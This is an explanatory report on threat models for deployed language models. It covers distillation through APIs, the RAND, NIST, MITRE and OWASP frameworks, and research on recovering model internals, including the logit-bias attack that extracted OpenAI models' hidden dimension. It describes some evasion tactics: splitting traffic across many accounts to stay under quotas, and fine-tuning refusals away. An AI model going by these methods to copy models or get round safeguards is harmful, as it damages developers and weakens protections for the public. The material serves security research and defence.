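# Threat models for access to deployed AI models: query access, distillation and open release

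## What a deployed model exposes to the people who use it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, and a deployed model is one that people outside the company that built it can use. Most of these people have no direct access to the model, which stays on the provider's computers. They type into a chat window, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface). The weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, need the closest guarding because whoever holds them can run and alter the model without its developer. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which makes them awkward but possible to steal.

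A provider that guards its model's weights perfectly can still lose much of their value, because it sells the model's answers, and every useful answer carries some information about the model. A competitor who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that American developers have spent heavily on cybersecurity and on programmes against disloyal staff, but distillation bypasses these defences because it requires no access to the weights. The provider also can't simply reveal less in each answer, because that would hurt legitimate users too. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for a paper and a rival may want as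 training material. Cutting steps out of the proof spoils it for both.

It is hard to say how much a provider loses this way. Toner told the senators that distillation lets a competitor speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, but not steal one wholesale, and that public information does not show how large the benefit is. CNAS thinks the benefit is substantial but concedes that measuring it directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

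### How an answer comes about

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Say the text so far is "Take the tablets with", and only three continuations are in play: "food" with a logit of 2, "water" with 1 and "milk" with 0. Their probabilities come to about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. In the simplest set-up the software draws one token at those odds, adds it to the text, and starts again with the next.

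Some APIs return log-probabilities along with the text. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of p_i, which equals z_i minus a term that is the same for every token. A user can therefore subtract one token's log-probability from another's to get the difference between their logits. One response with log-probabilities also shows directly that "water" has a 24 per cent chance. A user who sees only text gets a single sample per request, and would have to send the same request about 1,850 times to estimate that figure with a standard error of one percentage point.

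Training sets the weights, which determine all these scores, in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by having it imitate good solutions and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems and the training procedure rewards success. The model also learns to refuse dangerous requests during post-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. Some providers sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model but keeps the weights on its own systems.

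Distillation is the same kind of training, but the examples come from another model, called the teacher. The developer adjusts the weights of the model being trained, called the student, until it is likely to give answers like the teacher's. The practice is legitimate in itself. Toner noted that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way from its own larger ones.

Many current models also write out a reasoning trace, the text in which they work through a task before giving a final answer. These traces are useful training data for a student model because they contain intermediate steps that the answer may leave out.

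### What there is to protect, and from whom

Security researchers start from a threat model, which is a statement of what somebody wants to protect, from whom, and what the attacker can see, do and spend. For a deployed model, the first asset is the weights, which RAND, an American policy research institute, has called the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. The second is the model's capabilities, which an attacker can partly acquire without the weights. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the capabilities that distillers target: mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, image interpretation, and general problem-solving.

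A deployed model can also expose its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes this reasoning as a record that can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce what the model can do. The campaign's operators got at the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

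A deployed model can also expose private data, because models can repeat passages from their training text, and that text may include material that was never meant to be public. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) studies an adversary who has only API access and tries to extract exact fragments of the training data. In the targeted version of the attack, the adversary already knows how a document begins and tries to get the model to supply the rest.

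The last asset is the effect of the safeguards: refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring, and account rules. An attacker disables or evades these rather than stealing them. They matter more than they once did. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If such a safeguard fails, part of the case for releasing the model no longer holds.

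Potential attackers differ in their goals and resources. A rival developer wants capabilities and has the staff and chips to use what it collects. In 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running thousands of fraudulent accounts for this purpose. A state may want the same capabilities for its army or security services, and it can also try other methods, including espionage to steal the weights. Criminals usually have no interest in owning a model, and those who want a scam letter or malicious code will use whatever is cheapest.

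Students, researchers and hobbyists also probe models to see what they do, and the line between curiosity and competition is not always clear. Toner describes academic distillation of commercial models as common and largely accepted, provided that the result does not compete with the original. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls the use of closed APIs for distillation a long-standing grey area. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, for example, come partly from closed models, and Elon Musk's xAI turned out to have distilled from OpenAI. Writers also define "adversarial distillation" differently. CNAS reserves the term for extraction that serves a foreign adversary, which would exclude xAI, while the Frontier Model Forum associates it with covert access and violations of terms of use. The broader definition, distillation without the permission of the teacher's provider, is more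 useful for a threat model because the technique is the same whoever uses it.

### The ladder of access

What any of these people can do depends on the access the provider gives them. The forms of access can be ranked by how much of the model they expose.

| What the user has | What an honest user gains | What an attacker gains | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers | Training material for a student; help with a harmful task if the safeguards fail | Yes |
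| Text with token probabilities | A measure of how strongly the model favoured each token | A finer view of the model's computations, and clues to its design and training data | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | A way to check how the model reached its answer | Worked solutions to train on | Yes |
| A fine-tuning service | A version adapted to the user's own data | A chance to train refusals away | Yes, including the adapted version |
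| Downloaded weights | Private use and free modification, with no provider involved | The whole model, without the provider's filters or monitoring | No |

"Yes" in the last column means only that the provider can stop further access, for example by closing an account. It cannot take back answers that someone has already saved, or a student model trained on them.

Query access, the lowest level of access, is enough to copy a model. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates such attacks as low to moderate in difficulty and says they are relatively easy where the provider sets no access controls or query limits. It adds that an attacker can practise on the copy, unobserved, before attacking the original.

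At the next level of access, the provider decides how many token probabilities to show. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability*, common APIs return them for at most 20 candidate tokens at each step, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) want outside safety testers to have log-probabilities because these make test results less noisy. They also warn that a tester could use them to work out internal details such as the model's size.

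Providers have cut back access to reasoning traces more than any other kind of access. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models that Javaheri and colleagues examined return a summary of the trace and hide the original. This also hurts honest users. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects that customers are billed for the hidden tokens and need them, since the trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

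It is uncertain whether the summary protects the provider. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work and found, by O'Shei's account, that they learned more from exact traces than from high-level summaries. Javaheri and colleagues, working mainly on mathematics with small students, had a weak model expand the summaries into approximate traces. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these rebuilt traces improved about as much as students trained on full ones. The two studies differ in their tasks and in the amount of further training, so both results may well be right, but the second suggests that summaries alone may not be enough to protect a provider.

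A fine-tuning service does not fit neatly on the ladder, because it mostly changes what the user can do to the model and adds little to what the user can see. A provider might well sell fine-tuning while showing neither probabilities nor traces. The provider still has the advantage of being able to inspect the customer's examples before training and test the resulting model afterwards.

The developer of a closed model can change it, limit who gets it, take it offline and watch what each customer does with it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer loses that control over their copies, and nobody can recall the model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* draws this contrast and gives a recent example of a model that went from closed to open. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began serving its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July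 27, so it had eleven days in which it could have shut the model off. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, so hardly anyone will run it at home. But a company with enough hardware can run it for others under whatever rules it likes.

Releasing a model's weights increases some risks much more than others. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reports that attacks to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data are only marginally stronger against open-weight models than against closed ones. But release removes almost all the protection that safeguards provide, because anyone can fine-tune the safety training away at modest cost and run the model without its accompanying filter. The review also notes that attacks developed on open weights sometimes work against other models, so one developer's release can weaken another's defences.

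### Copying a model and misusing it

A rival can abuse access to a model by training a student model on its answers, and a criminal can abuse it by getting help with a cyberattack. People often discuss these abuses together, but the harms are different. Copying deprives the developer of its investment and its lead, while misuse hurts third parties and may not hurt the developer at all.

Distillation and misuse are understandably confused, because to a provider's monitoring staff both are customers breaking the rules. Toner accordingly treats distillation as one kind of misuse, alongside scams and cyberattacks. Some defences also protect against both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives two reasons for securing a model's weights: preventing misuse and protecting intellectual property. A thief who got the weights would do damage in both ways.

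Copying can also lead to misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also presents distillation as a safety issue. The argument is sound but incomplete. There is no particular reason to expect a student model trained only on coding answers to learn the teacher's refusals, but the copier can add safeguards of its own. Both companies also have a commercial interest in stopping copies. In a pilot test of 27 models' willingness to assist terrorists, the Combating Terrorism Center article ranked Anthropic's Claude among the two safest, and MiniMax, one of the three companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, was close behind.

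Open release shows that copying and misuse are separate harms. A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence has agreed to let others copy the model, but this does not reduce the risk of misuse.

Anyone proposing a defence therefore has to specify which harm it is meant to prevent. One request that Anthropic links to distillation asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to back its findings with complete reasoning. A filter for questions about weapons or malware will let this through, and should, because the request itself is harmless. It becomes an attack only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Capping the number of requests per account and hiding every reasoning trace makes copying a model harder, but it doesn't stop a swindler who wants one convincing letter to a pensioner, since that takes a single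 request and no reasoning trace.

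## How security frameworks classify access

Defenders of a deployed model start from a list of possible attacks, and several organisations publish one. The lists differ mainly because their compilers wanted to protect different things: model weights, software systems in general, or the public that a release might help or harm. As a result, a customer who pays for a model's answers and trains a rival model on them is treated as an attacker in some lists and barely mentioned in others.

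### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. A bank's security team would recognise most of them, such as unpatched software, guessed passwords, bribed employees and USB sticks left in the car park. Five are specific to AI. Three of these are ways to run malicious code on the developer's systems, and the other two are distillation and model extraction, which here means working out the weights from the model's answers.

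The experts disagreed widely about extraction, which some thought very easy and others thought plainly infeasible. Most agreed that nobody knew much about how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

RAND also defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
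| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged level 5 unattainable at the time.

This scale ranks attackers by their capacity for hacking, so a customer who distils a model is hard to place on it. RAND put the measures against such customers at level 3 and above. At level 3, the provider limits the rate at which it answers queries from any one set of credentials. It also looks for query patterns that suggest distillation, across each user's sessions and across all users, and it blocks the queries and suspends accounts in severe cases. Level 4 adds small random changes to the output, such as noise on the log-probabilities. At level 5, every answer takes the same time to compute, so attackers can't learn anything from the timing.

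A system can therefore meet level 2, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professionals, without any defence against distillation. RAND generally introduced a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack, although it adjusted the results in consultation with the experts. Leaving distillation defences out of level 2 suggests that RAND did not expect that level's attackers to manage distillation. That fits poorly with its online guide, where RAND calls copying through queries relatively easy if no limits exist.

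The rate limit also works much better against weight extraction than against distillation. RAND estimated that even at 100 tokens per second, an attacker would probably need months to extract all the weights. A distiller needs far less output. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) trained small student models on answers to 5,231 school mathematics problems. If each answer ran to 500 tokens, a single account at RAND's limit could collect that many answers in a little over seven hours. A serious attacker would want much more data, but would also have more than one account. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits on systems with access to the weights, with some calling them extremely useful and others ineffective, and each view may be right for a different attack.

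RAND left two large subjects out of its study, open-weight models and the misuse of legitimate APIs. It excluded open-weight models because there is no value in guarding one copy of a public file. RAND does treat a public API, including one that returns log-probabilities or offers fine-tuning, as a place where the weights need protection, but it considers only whether the weights could leak through the API. The study therefore doesn't cover a customer who uses fine-tuning to train away refusals, because that customer hasn't stolen the weights.

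These choices matter because AI developers borrowed from them. The large developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. RAND observed in 2024 that such frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand but lacked concrete security plans, and it offered its own levels as a rough blueprint. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework graded its security recommendations by RAND's levels. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also treated security mainly as preventing theft of the weights. A developer therefore nominally takes on some monitoring for distillation if it aims for RAND's level 3, but not if it aims for level 2.

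In practice, providers deal with distillation outside these frameworks, through rate limits, monitoring for coordinated accounts and terms of service. This division is somewhat odd because safety frameworks protect a model's weights on account of its dangerous capabilities, and a student model might learn the same capabilities from the teacher's answers. The developer could then have kept every commitment about its weights without achieving the purpose of those commitments. How often a student would learn that much is an empirical question.

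### NIST, MITRE and OWASP

The American standards agency NIST takes in more than the weights. Its taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants, can do and knows. An attacker may want to disrupt the service, make the system work against its purpose, obtain confidential information, or get round restrictions on harmful use. There are four capabilities:

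- **Training data control:** the attacker can insert or alter some of the examples that the model learns from.
- **Query access:** the attacker can send inputs and receive outputs.
- **Resource control:** the attacker can alter documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.
- **Model control:** the attacker can change the model's parameters.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the degree of query access depends on how much control the user has over generation and how rich the output is. Control over generation includes settings such as temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more or less random. Rich output includes log-probabilities or several alternative answers. These degrees of access match the lower part of the ladder of access fairly well.

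Model control is a much broader category that includes both fine-tuning through a public API and downloading the weights. Grouping them makes sense because an attacker can use either to remove a model's refusals. But a provider keeps some control over a fine-tuning service and none over published weights, so anyone who uses the taxonomy to plan defences has to consider the two separately.

Distillation has no entry in NIST's glossary. The nearest term is model extraction, which the taxonomy classifies as a privacy attack and defines as obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters. In this field, "privacy" covers the secrecy of the model as well as of personal data. The discussion of older, predictive models comes closer to distillation. Vassilev and colleagues report research showing that an attacker cannot recover such a model exactly, and that even building a functionally equivalent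 one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. This offers providers little reassurance about distillation, because a student model can be useful for tasks such as writing code without matching the teacher on every input.

The misuse category has a similar gap. It covers attackers who deliberately circumvent technical restrictions, for instance by manipulating a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. It therefore excludes people who commit fraud or distill the model using requests that it does not refuse, since they have not circumvented any restriction.

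MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the American government, catalogues attacks by the steps an attacker takes. The May 2026 edition of its *ATLAS* (2020) lists sixteen "tactics", or aims that an attacker pursues along the way, and one of them is gaining access to a model. This includes indirect access through a product that someone else has built on the model. Such access matters because, as MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* explains, many products rely on the same few models and so share their weaknesses. An attacker can look for a flaw through the model's own API and then use it against a company that bought the service.

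MITRE covers distillation directly but calls it *Extract AI Model*. The attacker queries a model repeatedly, collects the outputs, and trains a separate model offline to mimic it. NIST uses "extraction" to mean recovering a model's parameters, while MITRE uses it to mean training an imitator. RAND's 2024 study separates the two, but RAND's online guide follows MITRE's usage. If a company asks a supplier whether its product prevents model extraction, the supplier could truthfully say yes while meaning a different attack from the one the company has in mind.

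MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* groups this kind of copying with leaks of private training data because both happen through the inference API. The grouping is useful to whoever monitors the API. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* takes a narrower view of the damage, describing a thief who gains unlimited use of a service without paying its owner. That would fit a small firm trying to avoid fees, but not a rival laboratory trying to catch up with the leaders.

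OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer organisation whose ranked lists of risks are popular with software engineers. Its first list for applications built on language models had an entry called "Model Theft". The 2025 list puts copying a model through an API under "Unbounded Consumption", together with floods of requests that crash a service or run up its owner's bill. The grouping makes sense because a quota helps against all of these. But a quota applies to an account, so a campaign that splits its traffic among hundreds of accounts may stay within the quota on each.

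### Access as the developer's choice

Security catalogues take the form of access as given and list what can go wrong with it. Other writers treat it as the developer's choice. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep their models on their own or rented servers and let people use them remotely, instead of distributing the software, so as to withhold dangerous capabilities while still allowing safe uses. Shevlane recognized that the developer must both restrict how people use the model and stop them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Distillation threatens the second kind of control, because a customer who can train a good enough copy no longer has to go through the developer.

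Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, objected to classifying models as simply open or closed and set out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Closed release concentrates power in a few companies, while open release makes risks harder to control. The gradient is a clear improvement on the open/closed split, but it is coarse at the API level, where distillation happens. An API that returns only plain text would be at the same level as one that also provides log-probabilities, full reasoning traces and fine-tuning.

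*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a finer gradient of release options would not show whether people can use a model once it is available. It breaks access down into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and interfaces for working with the model) and utility (what the model can do for its users, for instance in which languages).

Their example for resourcing is Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta published for download. In early 2025, running it on one's own machines took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. A much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 would run on a personal computer. Closed models come with chat windows that anyone can use, and Solaiman and colleagues note that easy interfaces serve malicious users as well as honest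 ones. They cite apps built on image models that people have used to make intimate pictures of others, sometimes children, without consent. For a criminal with no technical skill, a closed chatbot may well be easier to get and use than an open model that needs eight such chips.

This is a helpful correction to any ranking of access based only on how much of the model is exposed. Solaiman and colleagues also suggest that the cost of generating large volumes of output may deter malicious users. That seems doubtful for small-scale distillation. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, so 5,231 answers of 500 tokens each would have cost about $39, plus a little for the questions.

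### An attacker written as a triple

None of these frameworks lets a researcher state precisely how strong a distiller is. Libon and colleagues found that this gap had weakened the research on output perturbation, the practice of altering a model's responses so that they teach a student less. Researchers had tested nearly all of these defences against an attacker who sends each prompt exactly once and trains on whatever comes back. A real attacker might do better, but the field had no standard way to specify how much better. Libon and colleagues propose to write every threat model as a triple:

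(Q, D, P)

Q, the query budget, is the total number of calls the attacker can make to the API. D, the data budget, is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. P, the interface profile, is a structured description of what the attacker can send and what comes back. Anything the attacker does on their own machines, such as deleting bad answers or training the student, doesn't count against either budget, because the provider can't control it.

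It may seem fussy to count calls and prompts separately. Suppose that an attacker has 5,000 mathematics problems with known solutions, and that the teacher gets any problem right 70 per cent of the time. One call per problem yields about 3,500 correct answers. If the attacker sends each failed problem again, up to twice more, the expected number of calls is

5,000 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3²) = 6,950

and the expected number of problems with a correct answer is

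5,000 × (1 − 0.3³) = 4,865.

An attacker who never repeats a problem would also get 4,865 correct answers from 6,950 calls, but would need 6,950 problems to do it. The two attackers have the same Q and a different D. (Real problems vary in difficulty, so repeating the failures would work somewhat less well than this.)

The difference between the two budgets matters because good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers, while another call costs a few cents or less. When Q is larger than D, the attacker can repeat prompts and keep the best answers. When Q is smaller, the attacker has to pick the prompts that are likely to improve the student model most. Reporting only the size of the dataset obscures these choices. Libon and colleagues knew of no earlier work on extraction from language models that separated the two budgets.

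Q depends on the provider as well as the attacker. Quotas, monitoring and account closures lower it, and an attacker who evades them raises it again. Price also affects Q. According to figures that Solaiman and colleagues collected in early 2025, the same money bought nearly fourteen times as many output tokens from DeepSeek v3 as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The interface profile has three stages, which follow a request through the system:

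1. **Input channels.** The prompt is the basic one. An API may also accept a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole exchange), sampling settings such as temperature, earlier turns of a conversation, or a prefill, which is text that the model must use as the beginning of its own answer.
2. **Provider-side processing.** Between the model and the customer, the provider may filter the output for safety or copyright, cut it short, or replace a reasoning trace with a summary.
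3. **Output channels.** The customer always gets text, and may also get log-probabilities for some or all tokens, or a record of the model's calls to software tools.

The provider decides on each component separately, and a single component can change whether a defence is judged effective, as Libon and colleagues found when they added prefill to an otherwise plain interface. At the second stage, only the effect on the attacker matters, whatever the provider's reason. For example, a company might summarise traces to make its service feel faster and still make distillation harder.

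In this example, one attacker with 10,000 prompts and enough money for 40,000 calls targets two real APIs as they stood in the first half of 2026. The budgets are invented, but the API profiles contain the features that Libon and colleagues report for each provider.

| | DeepSeek's API | Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| D | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| P: input channels | Prompt and prefill | Prompt; Anthropic has removed prefill |
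| P: provider-side processing | Content filters | Content filters; summaries of reasoning traces |
| P: output channels | Text | Text |

The attacker can ask each question four times in either case, but only DeepSeek's API allows prefill, which lets the attacker dictate how an answer begins. A defence that passed its tests behind Anthropic's interface would need new tests before DeepSeek could rely on it, or if Anthropic brought prefill back. Libon and colleagues advise researchers to set budgets by considering what an attacker could afford compared with the next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch, rather than by the size of whichever benchmark is at hand.

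The triple also has limitations. Q counts calls but not how much each one returns, which can range from a sentence to a forty-page proof. The framework places no limit on the attacker's computing power, which is prudent for testing a defence but doesn't help in judging who could build a strong student model. It also describes only distillation through an API. DeepSeek publishes the weights of models such as v3, so anyone who wants to copy one of those can download it, and no value of P represents that kind of access.

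The frameworks are least detailed about intermediate levels of access. Only the newest has a separate category for reasoning traces, and the frameworks tend to group fine-tuning services under a broader category.

| Framework | Text only | Token probabilities | Reasoning traces | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Copying, from level 3; misuse left out | Noise added at level 4 | No measure | Leaks of weights only | Left out |
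| Vassilev and colleagues | Recovery of parameters and evasion of safeguards; no entry for distillation | Counted as richer output | No category of their own | Model control | Model control |
| MITRE | Copying and leaks of training data | Not separated from text | Not separated from text | Under model access in general | Under model access in general |
| Solaiman | Hosted or API access | Not separated from API access | Not separated from API access | Not separated from API access | Downloadable or fully open |
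| Libon and colleagues | Q, D and a basic P | Output channel in P | Provider-side processing in P | Left out | Left out |

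## Recovering a model's internals from its responses

An attacker can recover the parameters of a small enough model from its answers using only school algebra. Researchers have recovered the last layer of commercial language models by using two optional API settings that the providers have since restricted.

### Solving for a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied cloud services that let customers train a predictive model and, in some cases, charge other people for each prediction. Many of these models were logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from n numerical features. A logistic regression has one weight per feature and one extra number, the bias b. If the model returns probability p for features x, then

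ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The left-hand side is the log-odds, and w·x is the sum of every feature multiplied by its weight. The attacker chose x and can see p, so each query gives a linear equation in n + 1 unknowns. Solving for all of them takes n + 1 queries, provided no equation follows from the others.

Suppose that a lender's model predicts whether a borrower will default. Feature x₁ is 1 if the borrower has missed a payment, and x₂ is 1 if the borrower owns a home. The attacker invents three borrowers:

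- With neither feature, p is 26.9 per cent and the log-odds are −1, so b = −1.
- With only a missed payment, p is 73.1 per cent and the log-odds are 1, so w₁ + b = 1 and w₁ = 2.
- With only a home, p is 18.2 per cent and the log-odds are −1.5, so w₂ + b = −1.5 and w₂ = −0.5.

The attacker now has the whole model and can work out the result for a home-owner who has missed a payment without paying the lender for a fourth answer. The log-odds are 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, a probability of 62.2 per cent.

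Tramèr and colleagues extracted models like this with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They trained the target models themselves on public data, as stand-ins for real victims' models. The number of queries needed depends on the number of features, not on how much data the owner trained on. This makes it harder to recoup the cost of an expensive training run by charging per prediction.

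Returning only the predicted label and hiding the probability is a partial defence. Tramèr and colleagues still produced copies that matched the original on more than 99 per cent of inputs for several kinds of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Why deep networks are harder

A deep network passes its input through many layers with non-linear steps in between, so an attacker can't recover its parameters by solving linear equations. The attacker can still adjust a candidate network until it reproduces the original's answers. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a network with 2,225 parameters, and after 11,125 queries their copy agreed with it on more than 99.9 per cent of test inputs. A large language model is harder to copy this way, partly because it has billions of parameters.

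Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that even a complete record of a network's answers would not determine its weights. In a common type of network, doubling the weights and bias feeding into a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons. An attacker can therefore hope at most for a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same output for every input. Even that can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks that respond only to a tiny region of possible inputs, and the number of queries needed to find that region grows exponentially with the network's width.

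Most attackers would settle for less than equivalence, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two such goals. Accuracy extraction aims for a copy that is right as often as the original, while fidelity extraction aims for one that gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. If the original labels a photograph of a wolf "husky", an accurate copy should label it "wolf" and a faithful one "husky". Someone who wants a useful product for free will want accuracy. Fidelity matters more for rehearsing an attack, because an input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the original too.

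A copy can come close to the original model's accuracy with few labels. Jagielski and colleagues trained a model on 73,257 labelled pictures of house numbers, and it read 97.4 per cent of new ones correctly. A copy trained on the same pictures, but with only 250 labels, all from the original model, scored 95.8 per cent. Distillation of language models is mostly this kind of accuracy extraction. Fidelity, or agreement with the original's outputs, was harder to achieve. In a test with pictures of clothing, copies trained on the original's exact training set agreed with it on only about 93.4 per cent of new pictures and 60 per cent of random inputs. They differed where the output depended on the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples.

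To get past the limits on fidelity, Jagielski and colleagues calculated the weights directly instead of training a copy. Their target was a two-layer network whose hidden neurons output zero until their input becomes positive. As the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the output forms a series of straight segments, and the change in slope at each bend reveals one neuron's weights. The attack worked, but it required raw scores at 64-bit precision. Later researchers extended it to somewhat deeper networks of this type. It doesn't work on commercial language models, which take in tokens that an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts, contain other kinds of components, and return rounded numbers.

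### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started from the output end instead. Just before it chooses a token, a language model has condensed the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of d numbers. It multiplies this by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get the list of logits z:

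z = W h

The vocabulary is much larger than d. Meta's first LLaMA models, for instance, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Every list of logits the model produces is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so all the possible lists lie in a d-dimensional subspace.

Take a toy model with four tokens and d = 2. The table shows its logits for three prompts:

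| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| water | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| milk | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| juice | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An attacker who sees only the last three columns may notice that the third list is twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt would give another combination of the first two lists. The number of independent lists, which is the rank of the matrix that all the lists form, therefore stays at 2, and the attacker learns that d = 2.

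The attacker has also learned W up to an unknown invertible 2 × 2 matrix, G. The lists for prompts 1 and 2 span the same plane as the two columns of W, so the attacker can use them as the columns of a substitute matrix, W′. This matrix equals W G, where the columns of G are the hidden states for those prompts, (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker can't see or work out these hidden states, because W h and (W G)(G⁻¹h) give the same logits for every invertible G. With W′ in place of W, prompt 3 has the hidden state (−1, 2) instead of (5, 0), and the logits are the same either way. In a real model, G has d × d unknown entries. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could in principle remove about half of this uncertainty, but they had no efficient way to do it.

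Rounding errors complicate the count because they make every new list look slightly independent of the others. The usual solution is to calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the lists spread out in each independent direction. The first d values are large and the rest are close to zero. In tests on six open models, the biggest drop between consecutive values came within one place of the true d for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

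No commercial API returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also had a setting called logit bias, which let users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used it to push unlikely tokens into the top five. If they added B to token i, and R was the model's favourite token anyway, the two log-probabilities gave

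z_i − z_R = (log p_i − log p_R) − B

Each query revealed the logits of four more tokens relative to the reference token R, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took about 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the model's hidden dimension, d, took fewer queries because it required logits for only slightly more than d tokens.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the recovered sizes were exactly right:

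| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension d | Cost of finding d | Cost of recovering W, up to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for attacks that Carlini and colleagues chose not to carry out, to protect the weights. They deleted the data from the attacks they did carry out.

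OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested forbidding logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. An attacker can still recover logits from logit bias alone, by adjusting the biases and checking which token ranks highest, but the best such method took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. A provider could also remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, but that would inconvenience developers who use it to control what the model writes.

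### What the last layer is worth

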